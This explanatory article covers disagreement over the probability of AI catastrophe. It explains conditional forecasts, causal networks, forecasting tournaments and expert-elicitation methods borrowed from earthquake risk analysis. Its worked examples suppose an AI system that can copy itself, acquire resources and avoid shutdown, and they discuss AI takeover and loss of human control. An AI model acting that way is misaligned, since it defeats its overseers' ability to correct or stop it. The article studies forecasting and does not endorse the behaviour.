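# Locating disagreements about AI catastrophe with conditional forecasts and causal models

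## What people disagree about, and what a conditional forecast can show

Forecasters use "AI catastrophe" to mean an event in which AI systems kill a large part of humanity, drive it to extinction, or permanently take away its control over its own future. Some people who have studied the subject for years put the probability far below 1%, while others put it above 50%. Polls measure this disagreement but don't explain it. In the past few years, researchers have tried to explain it with conditional forecasts and causal models. A conditional forecast estimates how likely a catastrophe would be if some other event happened first. A causal model combines many such estimates into a diagram of which events lead to which others. If two people answer the same conditional questions, a researcher can compare their answers to find the event at which their expectations start to differ.

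### How far apart the estimates are

The disagreement became public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. His concern was future systems, and *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considers the current risks low. A month later, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave about a 50% chance that everyone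 dies because of smarter-than-human AI. He believes that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, by contrast, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. He mainly disputes recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI system could design a better successor, which would design a better one still, at an accelerating pace and without human help. He argues that existing systems improve particular components under human direction, which is far from a self-sustaining process. He compares this to research on the origin of life, where scientists can make many parts of a cell but still cannot assemble a living one. Axios, however, counts a growing ability to speed up AI research among the past year's leaps. Klainerman gives no probabilities,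 so we can tell that he disagrees with Hubinger but not by how much.

Larger samples show the same spread. The most informative is still the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to that question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%. The wording does not seem to have mattered much to the median. The survey asked everyone who completed it about such outcomes in two ways, using four differently worded questions in all, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a median of 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the fourth.

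Kauk also asked 241 large language models the same question. Their answers clustered around 10%, with nine-tenths between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk doubts that the models reached this agreement independently. Nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and the models were probably averaging what people have written. Anyone who asks a chatbot for the risk will get a plausible middle figure that doesn't show how much people disagree.

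*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This suggests widespread unease but doesn't show how likely the researchers think a catastrophe is, since someone could hold that view whether they put the probability at 2% or 60%.

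### The 2022 tournament

The attempt to explain such numbers began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which researchers affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. They recruited experts in particular dangers, including AI, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the organisers had the two groups work together and gave them incentives to share persuasive arguments. The organisers hoped the groups would move closer to agreement or at least find out why they did not.

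AI experts and superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts over months in which each group could read the other's case. Afterwards, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13%, a nearly sixfold difference. For extinction by 2100, the medians were 3% and 0.38%, a nearly eightfold difference. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* also gives these extinction figures.

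The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, suspected that participants failed to converge because many had barely met the arguments for AI risk before, and a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. That was a fair complaint about the 2022 design, but participants in a smaller 2023 follow-up spent far more hours on AI alone and also changed their forecasts little.

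Rosenberg and colleagues also report a tournament result that is harder to dismiss. The experts and the superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI but still held very different views about extinction over the next seventy-five years. Waiting to see what happens in the next few years may therefore not bring the two groups together, so it is important to know which near-term events, if any, they would interpret differently.

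### What a probability means here

Nobody can support a probability of AI catastrophe with past cases, the way a doctor can point to earlier patients when saying that an operation carries a 10% risk of complications. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects to figures like Hubinger's because nobody has observed AI cause an extinction and no established field has a record of predicting one, yet a number from a senior scientist sounds to most people like an expert measurement.

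Gold is right about the evidence. His objection is strong if we treat Hubinger's 10% as a measurement of the world, but much weaker if we treat it as a description of what Hubinger believes. In the work on conditional forecasts, a probability is a degree of belief. Someone who puts a catastrophe at 10% is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn that holds ten red balls and ninety white ones. Even if the belief is badly founded, we can still compare its strength with that of other people's beliefs and of the same person's beliefs about other things.

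These estimates are rough. Irving says he claims no precision for his 50%, and Axios notes that inside an AI laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. A difference between 10% and 15% matters little, but the gap between 0.38% and 50% is too large to come from rounding, and gaps of that size need an explanation.

### Conditional probability

People disagree about the probability of a distant event U, the outcome question, such as an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The conditional probability P(U|C) is the probability a person gives to U assuming that some earlier event C happens. To estimate it, the person considers only the futures in which C happens and asks in what share of them U also happens. In symbols, P(U|C) = P(U and C) / P(C). C need not cause U. An independent laboratory's report that an AI system can evade shutdown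 would do no damage by itself, but it could greatly raise a reader's estimate of U because of what it would reveal about the system.

U must happen either along with C or without it. Adding up the two possibilities gives the rule of total probability:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example with realistic figures. A worried participant starts with a 25% estimate of catastrophe by 2100, P(U), and thinks an event C has a 20% chance of happening. If C happens, the participant's estimate of catastrophe will fall to 6.2%; if it does not, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. These figures are consistent because 0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

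Under this rule, today's estimate, P(U), is a weighted average of the two estimates the person would hold later, with weights P(C) and 1 − P(C), so it always lies between them. If C happening would make someone more worried, C not happening must make them at least a little less worried. Someone who expects to become more worried on average should already be more worried.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model that starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its lower case uses 25%, which another group, Samotsvety Forecasting, gave in 2022 as the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. The 75% is conditional on developers racing ahead at full speed, while the 25% is unconditional. If we ignore differences in how the two groups define the event, one person could hold both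 numbers, even though they look like the views of a pessimist and a moderate. For example, someone who thinks full speed is one-third likely, and the danger negligible otherwise, would put the overall chance at a third of 75%, or 25%.

Forecasters have also begun to give conditional answers directly. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts estimated the chance that AI would cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. They answered once on the supposition that AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI a capable assistant, and once on the supposition that it is rapid, producing systems that match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. For a catastrophe by 2100 the median was 2% in the slow case and 10% in the rapid one. By 2050 it was 1% and 5%. An expert who shared both of the 2100 answers,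 thought rapid progress 25% likely and treated the slow case as the only alternative would arrive at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. At 75% likely, the same sum gives 8%. (Medians of a group need not obey the rule exactly, since a different person may sit in the middle for each question. Any one person's numbers should.)

### Two ways to disagree about the same event

The last two experts, at 4% and 8%, disagree only about how fast AI will progress. Other pairs disagree about what that progress would lead to, and nobody can tell from a pair's overall estimates which kind of disagreement they have. In the example below, C is the event that, by the end of 2030, an independent evaluator finds an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The example has two invented pairs of people who disagree, Ana and Ben, and Carla and Dev.

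| | P(C) | P(U given C) | P(U given not C) | P(U) today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 26% | 1% | 21% |
| Ben | 8% | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| Carla | 50% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| Dev | 50% | 5% | 1% | 3% |

Ana's 21% comes from 0.80 × 26% + 0.20 × 1%, and Ben's 3% from 0.08 × 26% + 0.92 × 1%. They agree completely about what the evaluator's finding would mean, so the whole gap of 18 percentage points between them comes from their disagreement about C, whether the evaluator will make that finding. At the end of 2030 they will know the answer, and both will then forecast 26% if the evaluator has made the finding and 1% if not. Until then, each thinks the other will probably have to revise their forecast more. Ana thinks it 80% likely that Ben will have to go up from 3% to 26%, and Ben thinks it 92% likely that Ana will have to come down from 21% to 1%.

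Carla and Dev start from the same two totals, 21% and 3%, and both give C even odds. If the evaluator makes the finding, Carla goes to 30% and Dev to 5%, a gap of 25 points. If the evaluator does not, they go to 12% and 1%, a gap of 11 points. The average of the two gaps is 18 points, which is the gap they have now. Whenever two people agree on P(C), and the same person will be more worried whatever the answer, the gap they should expect afterward equals the gap before. Learning the answer to C may narrow or widen the gap between Carla and Dev, but neither has reason to expect it to bring agreement, because they disagree about how likely U is given either answer.

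A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's probability for the outcome. C is therefore a crux for all four people, including Dev, who would go from 3% to 5% or 1% depending on the answer. But the answer would settle disagreement only between Ana and Ben. In ordinary conversation, people use "the crux of the disagreement" without distinguishing between changing someone's probability and settling a disagreement, and much of the later work measures the two separately.

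Real disagreements usually mix the two patterns, but one can sometimes tell which must be present. Suppose someone accepts the median expert's answers above, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and thinks that speeds in between carry risks in between. Even if they were certain that progress will be rapid, their estimate would not exceed 10%. Irving's estimate is 50%, and for a narrower event, since he means the death of everyone, while the experts were asked about the death of a tenth of humanity. The experts' deadline was 2100 and Irving sets none, but he thinks the coming decade is decisive, so presumably little of his 50% comes from after 2100. A different view of the speed of progress cannot explain the gap, so Irving must also think rapid progress is far more dangerous than the median expert does.

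Klainerman plainly doubts that AI will come to improve itself unaided. His essay gives no P(U|C), so we can't tell whether he would be as worried as Hubinger if AI did. If he would, the two of them resemble Ana and Ben, and events could settle their argument.

### From one question to a network

A researcher can also ask Carla and Dev about a further event, D, which is that by 2035 developers can reliably keep such systems under human control. Suppose they both give the catastrophe a 41% chance if C happens and D does not, and a 1% chance if C and D both happen. But Carla thinks that, given C, the developers have a 72.5% chance of failing, while Dev thinks they have a 10% chance of failing. Those figures reproduce Carla's 30% (0.725 × 41% + 0.275 × 1%) and Dev's 5% (0.10 × 41% + 0.90 × 1%). Their apparent disagreement about how dangerous the systems are is therefore a disagreement about whether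 developers will learn to control them. If C happens, finding out whether D happens too would bring their forecasts together.

The sums become hard to follow with more than two or three such events, so it helps to draw the events as a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of events joined by arrows, with a table giving each event's probability for each combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. Here, arrows run from C to D and from both C and D to U, so the table for U has four lines, one for each way C and D can turn out. Carla and Dev can each fill in the tables for the same diagram, and an analyst can then compare them line by line to find the entries responsible for most of the gap.

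Invented people can be given exact, consistent numbers and an event that cleanly divides them. With real people, each new question may only move the disagreement to a later event, until the only one left is the catastrophe itself. Irving expects something similar, and thinks the fundamental disputes about AI will stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. Whether he is right depends on two things people can investigate now: how much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe can be located with conditional forecasts and causal models, and how far anyone can trust forecasters' answers to such questions.

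## Choosing the outcome question and the forecasters

To compare people's conditional forecasts, a researcher must first decide which event to ask about and whom to ask. Both choices affect how large the initial disagreement looks. For their 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together eleven people who were worried about AI (the concerned group) and eleven who were not (the skeptical group). The concerned group's median forecast was more than 160 times the skeptics' for one description of the disaster, but only a third higher for another.

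### What counts as a catastrophe

People who warn about AI in public often have different events in mind. In September 2026, Hubinger estimated the probability of human extinction. The same month, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Humanity could lose control of its future without dying out, so Hubinger and Christiano could agree on every fact about AI and still give different probabilities.

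A forecasting question needs a more exact threshold. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked whether the human population would fall below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. The question in the 2023 study was about an "existential catastrophe", meaning either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" that begins before 2100. A collapse is unrecoverable if world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years.

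Either of these events can happen without the other. Suppose an AI-designed disease leaves 3,000 people alive in 2080, and their descendants repopulate the planet over the next few thousand years. The answer to the *Conditional Trees* question is then yes, and the answer to the 2023 question is no. If 500,000 people survive and the population never grows, the answers are reversed. If AI systems take over government and industry while eight billion people live on in comfort, the answer to both questions is no, even though humanity has irreversibly lost control of its future.

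The two studies also treat causation differently. In the 2023 study, AI counts as the cause if more than 80% of a panel believe the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. The panel would consist of researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. A nuclear war that grew out of a race to build AI could meet this test even if AI were not its immediate cause. The 2023 definition also excludes a future in which all humans choose to become digital.

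Details like these changed people's forecasts. One skeptic started at 0.1% after concentrating on the words "million years". They later went up, partly because they noticed that a disaster before 2100 would count even if the last survivors died in 2120 or 2220. They then came down from 0.3% to 0.2%, partly because they worked out that an economy below $1 trillion implied that at least 85% of the population had died. A concerned participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive. Some of the futures this participant feared fell outside the question, so the lower forecast did not necessarily mean they were less worried about losing control to AI.

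### How the gap changes with the event

Rosenberg and colleagues asked the same two groups about several events. The "wider set" in the table below consists of extinction caused by AI (deliberately, accidentally or through human misuse), a fall in population below half its 2023 level, and very low human well-being.

| Event | Concerned median | Skeptical median | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
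|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
| Death of over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of the wider set by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

The ratio falls at every step down the table, but the gap in percentage points grows before it shrinks. Whether the groups are closer on mass death than on existential catastrophe therefore depends on the measure. Percentage points matter more to someone weighing the expected cost of a disaster, while ratios are a better guide to how hard it would be to persuade a skeptic. A probability of 0.12% corresponds to odds of 1 to 832, and 20% to odds of 1 to 4. To get from one to the other, a skeptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Going from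 1% to 32% on mass death would take evidence only about 47 times as likely. (Ratios between tiny numbers are fragile, though. One skeptic admitted to arguing endlessly with themselves about how many zeros to put after the decimal point.)

The first two rows also roughly show where the disagreement arises. We can treat each pair of medians as one person's answers and assume that any existential catastrophe would involve the death of over 60% of people within five years. The skeptic then thinks that such a disaster has a 12% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe (0.12% divided by 1%), and the concerned person thinks it has a 62.5% chance (20% divided by 32%). These estimates differ about fivefold, while their estimates of the chance that AI will cause such a disaster differ 32-fold. Rosenberg and colleagues also conclude that the dispute is about more than whether a few people would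 survive. They suggest that skeptics may consider mass death more likely than existential catastrophe because people in remote places are hard to kill, or because societies would respond successfully.

### A dispute about timing, in part

The two groups expect the danger in different centuries, although their figures in the last row of the table are close. (The 40% and 30% are 100% minus the groups' median probabilities, 60% and 70%, that none of the outcomes would happen.) The concerned group's medians for the wider set of outcomes were 35% before 2100, 3% between 2100 and 2200, and 1% between 2200 and 3023. The skeptics' were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned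 group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom answered "never".

Much of the dispute about this century therefore seems to be about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the skeptics. But the skeptics expected a long delay between that point and AI dominance, arguing that many important tasks would still need people and that machines would take longer to gain physical abilities. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

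Despite their similar totals, the two groups may expect different disasters rather than the same one at different dates. The survey asked about each outcome separately for the period up to 2100, and the skeptics' medians add up to about 0.06% for extinction, 1% for a halving of the population and 6.5% for very low well-being. Very low well-being therefore made up more than four-fifths of the skeptics' total, while extinction made up about two-thirds of the concerned group's (15.5 points out of 23.5). These sums of medians are only approximate, and the concerned group's falls well short of its 35% median for the whole set of outcomes. Very low well-being meant a score below 4 out of 10 for the median country in the World Happiness Report. In 2020–2022 that country was Bolivia, which scored 5.684. Most of the skeptics' 6.5 points came from humans deliberately misusing AI, for example to create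 a global surveillance state, which would not require anyone to lose control of an AI system.

For the centuries after 2100, the survey asked only about the whole set of outcomes, so we can't tell how much of the skeptics' later risk is extinction. It also didn't ask the skeptics to forecast the risk if AI displaces humans by 2045. If the dispute were only about timing, their answers to that question would match the concerned group's. But a skeptic might expect displacement in 2450 and also expect it to be harmless whenever it comes. Some participants said they would not necessarily see displacement as a bad outcome.

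The concerned group also gave a much higher probability than the skeptics to the best outcome on the list, a world in which powerful AI is in wide use and well-being is above 8 out of 10. The medians for 2100 were 38% for the concerned group and 13.5% for the skeptics. The groups seem to disagree about how much AI will change human life this century, for better as well as for worse.

### Who answers

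The gap was so wide in 2023 partly because the researchers had looked for people who disagreed. They chose the skeptics from participants in the 2022 tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. Nine of the eleven were superforecasters. For the other group, they wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI.

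In the 2022 tournament, whose organisers had not selected people for their views, the two groups' medians for extinction differed about eightfold. In the 2023 study, which did select people for their views, the initial medians for existential catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%, a ratio of 250. Existential catastrophe is slightly broader than extinction, but that can hardly account for the difference. The 2023 medians therefore shouldn't be taken as the views of AI experts and forecasters in general.

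Selecting people with extreme views gives researchers a large disagreement to investigate, but it leaves out most of the people in between, such as the typical AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey, who gave 5%. The reasons someone at 25% disagrees with someone at 0.1% may be quite different from the reasons someone at 8% disagrees with someone at 3%. The group names can also mislead, since by the end of the study the least worried member of the concerned group was at 2.4% and the most worried skeptic was at 2%.

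Recruiting through a funder or its network is a good way to find people who can argue a position well, but it doesn't show how common that position is. Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism community recommended people for the concerned group. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the movement as increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat on a par with nuclear weapons, and reports critics' complaint that this distracts from present harms such as discrimination. People who considered the case for AI risk and rejected it are less likely to work in such a network, so its members' agreement is weak evidence that the case is sound. Members have probably also read and discussed many of the same things, so eleven of them provide less evidence than eleven people who reached their views separately.

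Large surveys reach people outside such networks, but their results depend heavily on how the question is asked. In UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The UCL researchers found "a very different story" from the preoccupation with existential threats. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because an open question measures what is on people's minds rather than how likely they think a particular event is. Someone can put extinction at 5% when asked for a number and still worry more about something else. To find out why two respondents disagree, a researcher would have to ask them follow-up conditional questions.

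A harder problem is that the worried people in these studies were mostly specialists and the skeptics mostly generalist forecasters. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of a person's view of the risk from those of forecasting aptitude, professional training or other differences between the groups. The superforecasters in their study tended to value questions about concrete harms, while the experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and alignment. This may be because skeptics want to see actual damage before they change their minds or because generalists find technical results hard to interpret, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

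The two groups in 2023 also spent different amounts of time on the project, with a median of 80 hours for skeptics and 31 for concerned participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study says that skeptics were more likely to finish tasks on time and may be more conscientious, while some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. Superforecasters' record of accuracy gives only limited reason to trust the skeptics more, because several concerned participants also had strong public records on short-run questions, and in one of the competitions behind the superforecasters' reputation the average question stayed open for only 214 days.

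A better design would also recruit worried superforecasters and unworried AI specialists. If the unworried specialists gave the same conditional forecasts as the unworried superforecasters, professional background would be less likely to explain the difference between the camps. The 2023 study had only two domain experts among its skeptics, too few for this comparison.

### A checklist for the outcome question

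- Could two people who knew everything that had happened by the deadline agree on the answer? A million-year collapse fails this test, because a judge in 2100 would still have to predict nearly all of it.
- Who decides whether AI caused the event? Does AI have to be the immediate cause, or is it enough that the event would not have happened without it?
- Is the answer clear for awkward cases, such as a few thousand survivors or a takeover in which nobody dies?
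- Does the question combine events that people fear for different reasons, such as extinction and a surveillance state? If so, forecasters should also give a probability for each one.
- Have the same people also forecast a narrower event, a wider event and a later deadline? Without those answers, a dispute about dates or survivors can look like a dispute about whether AI is dangerous at all.

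## Expert elicitation methods from risk analysis

Once researchers have chosen an outcome question and a group of forecasters, they must decide how the forecasters will answer and what to do when the answers conflict. Scientists and engineers who study the risks of volcanoes, nuclear reactors and toxic chemicals have long faced the same problem, and they call their methods expert elicitation. Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines this as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts" about an uncertain quantity, often as probability distributions, which show how likely each range of values is rather than giving a single best guess. Morgan warns against using elicitation as a cheap substitute for doing the science.

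Organisers can average conflicting answers, give more weight to experts who did well on test questions, ask the experts to agree on a distribution, or run the calculation separately for each view. There is little evidence about which works best. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the options for health care and found that recommendations on almost all of them lacked empirical support.

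The most useful precedent for AI is the analysis of earthquake risk at nuclear plants. In the 1980s, two large studies of the same plants produced very different estimates of that risk, and investigators traced much of the difference to particular inputs and to how the organisers had questioned the experts.

### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A coordinator sends every expert the same questionnaire, and the experts answer alone. The coordinator then circulates a summary, usually the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, along with the experts' anonymous reasons. The experts revise their answers, and after two or more rounds the coordinator reports the final median and often the remaining spread. Because the answers are anonymous, junior experts don't have to defer to famous ones.

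The median can be a poor summary when experts fall into two opposed groups. If six of eleven experts put a risk at 0.1% and five put it at 25%, the median is 0.1%, but it rises to 25% if just one of the six switches to the higher estimate.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in 1999. In twelve studies, Delphi groups did better than a plain average of judgments from people who had not interacted. They did worse in two studies and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured methods.

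In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the experts meet and try to agree on one distribution. They read a shared dossier of evidence and practise on a training question. Each then privately writes down a plausible range for the quantity, along with the median and two quartiles that divide the range into four equally likely parts. A facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the group all the curves, and the experts explain why theirs differ. The facilitator then asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The group agrees on a distribution for this observer and checks what it implies before accepting it.

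Experts can agree on what the observer would believe without giving up their own views, since someone who thinks a colleague is wrong can still accept that an outsider would take the colleague seriously. However, their disagreement then appears only as extra width in the final curve, so a reader who sees only that curve can't tell whether all the experts were unsure or two confident camps compromised.

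IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts first study the question alone and give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. They then see one another's answers under code names and discuss the evidence and any differences in how they read the question. After that, each expert privately gives a second estimate, which doesn't have to agree with anyone else's. The coordinator combines the second estimates mathematically, usually with equal weights.

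Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA in a 2018 study of the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups, asked them to forecast 14 physical and biological outcomes, and scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known. The pooled answers were almost always more accurate than individual answers, and discussion improved both, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. But Hemming and colleagues compared people's second answers with their first, so the trial doesn't show that IDEA is better than Delphi or SHELF.

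Discussion can make experts less confident. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, a study of New Zealand bays, found that experts became more consistent but less sure. Consensus can also hide how much people differ. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, on two flame retardants, notes that experts' opinions are often more diverse than official risk assessments suggest. The experts in that study also wanted to be able to answer "I don't know", because they considered this very different from having low confidence.

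### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, which come from the same field as the questions being studied and have answers that the organisers know or will soon learn. For every question of either kind, each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

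With 20 calibration questions, the ideal pattern is therefore 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would miss this pattern by at least as much as the expert did, by chance. An expert whose pattern is 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores about 0.83. One whose pattern is 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.00014, because half the answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them.

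The model also uses an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the accuracy score multiplied by the information score, or zero if accuracy is below a chosen cutoff. Even if the overconfident expert's information score were twice as high, the other expert would receive about 3,000 times as much weight. The combined distribution is a weighted average, which in practice may come from only a few members of the panel.

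Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the model as a key aid to decisions during the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat between 1995 and 2018. As evidence of its accuracy, they cite Colson and Cooke (2017), who examined 33 professional studies carried out after 2006. When Colson and Cooke scored the combined forecasts on the same questions that had set the weights, the weighted forecasts did better than equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. Because this was an easy test, they also set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and scored the forecasts on the remaining 20%. Measured by the product of accuracy and information, the weighted forecasts did better in 26 of the 33 studies, a result with about a one in a thousand chance if the methods were equally good.

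The gain came from narrower ranges, which made the weighted forecasts about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones on the held-out questions. Their accuracy score was only about three-quarters as high, so someone who mainly fears missing an extreme outcome might reasonably prefer equal weights.

### How investigators traced the gap between two earthquake studies

A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how likely a particular site is to experience shaking of a given strength in a given year. The analyst maps the zones where earthquakes start, estimates how often earthquakes of each size occur there, and models how the shaking weakens with distance. Few large earthquakes have struck the eastern United States, so experts have to supply many of these inputs there.

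*Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) recounts that the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1982 to assess the likelihood of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. An earthquake like the one that hit Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might happen elsewhere. The commission paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to study all 69 sites with operating plants east of the Rocky Mountains. The industry paid its own research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which covered 56 of those sites.

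Livermore sent questionnaires to eleven experts on where and how often earthquakes happen, and asked five others for models of ground motion. EPRI put its earthquake specialists into six teams, while a small group of analysts chose and weighted three ground-motion models.

The two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's estimates of the danger were consistently higher. A National Research Council panel reports that the studies' mean estimates initially differed by orders of magnitude. The medians were closer because one high estimate can raise a mean much more than a median. If four experts put the annual chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the median is 1 in 100,000 but the mean is about 1 in 4,800.

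To find out whether the calculations or the inputs explained the gap, Livermore and two consulting firms ran the same inputs through both studies' algorithms. The results were similar, according to the Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992), so most of the gap had to come from the inputs. Livermore had already identified three differences in a 1987 comparison. The studies had used different cutoffs for the smallest earthquake they counted and different ground-motion models, and only Livermore had corrected for local soil and rock. But as the National Research Council panel pointed out, these findings did not explain why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs.

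Expert 5, one of Livermore's five ground-motion specialists, had a very large effect. The Department of Energy compared the two studies' median estimates for shaking of 0.2g (a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity) with and without Expert 5.

| Livermore's median hazard divided by EPRI's | With Expert 5 | Without Expert 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) site, all nuclear sites | 1.67 | 1.06 |
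| Average over all nuclear sites | 2.78 | 1.69 |
| Typical site on rock | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| Average over sites on soil | 3.59 | 2.30 |

At a typical site, leaving out Expert 5 nearly closed the gap between the medians, but a substantial difference remained at some sites, especially those on soil. Being an outlier was not in itself a good reason to leave him out, but his model was also generally inconsistent with measurements from the 1988 Saguenay earthquake in Quebec, as the Department of Energy reports, and he later changed it.

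According to the Department of Energy, the consultants at Risk Engineering also found that four experts had given unrealistically wide ranges for how often earthquakes happen. One expert's range for the average interval between earthquakes above magnitude 5 in the Charleston zone ran from 20 days to 2,290 years. If the two ends were equally likely, the expected rate would be about nine such earthquakes a year. EPRI's inputs had faults too. One of its teams had not fully accounted for past earthquakes near the Savannah River nuclear site, and Risk Engineering advised against using that team's input there.

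The wide ranges came partly from the form of the question. Seismologists describe earthquake frequency with the formula log N = a − bm, where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude m. Livermore had asked for separate ranges for a and b, although the two depend on each other. In an invented example, an expert's best estimates are a = 3 and b = 1, which imply a magnitude 6 earthquake once in 1,000 years. The expert thinks a could be anywhere from 2.25 to 3.75 and b from 0.8 to 1.2. If the analyst combines these freely, the interval between such earthquakes could be from 11 to 89,000 years. But if the expert knows how often magnitude 3.75 earthquakes happen, a high a must go with a high b, and the interval runs only from about 350 to 2,800 years.

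In 1992 Livermore interviewed the experts again. It explained the problem, showed them the historical record and the consequences of their earlier answers, and asked how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes. Sobel reports that their preferred values hardly changed, but their uncertainty shrank greatly. Livermore also interviewed the ground-motion experts again after a workshop on recent research. At 0.2g, the mean hazard fell by a factor of 5 to 30. The new earthquake frequencies alone reduced it by a factor of about 5, and the new ground-motion inputs alone by a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site.

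The National Research Council panel considered the remaining differences small enough to count as satisfactory agreement. A later committee was more cautious. Its guidelines for such studies, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), state that "no completely satisfactory explanation" had emerged. The second round had changed the questions, the feedback and some of the science at the same time. Livermore had also told the experts what was wrong with their earlier answers, so the new estimates were not an independent check on EPRI's.

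### The SSHAC procedure

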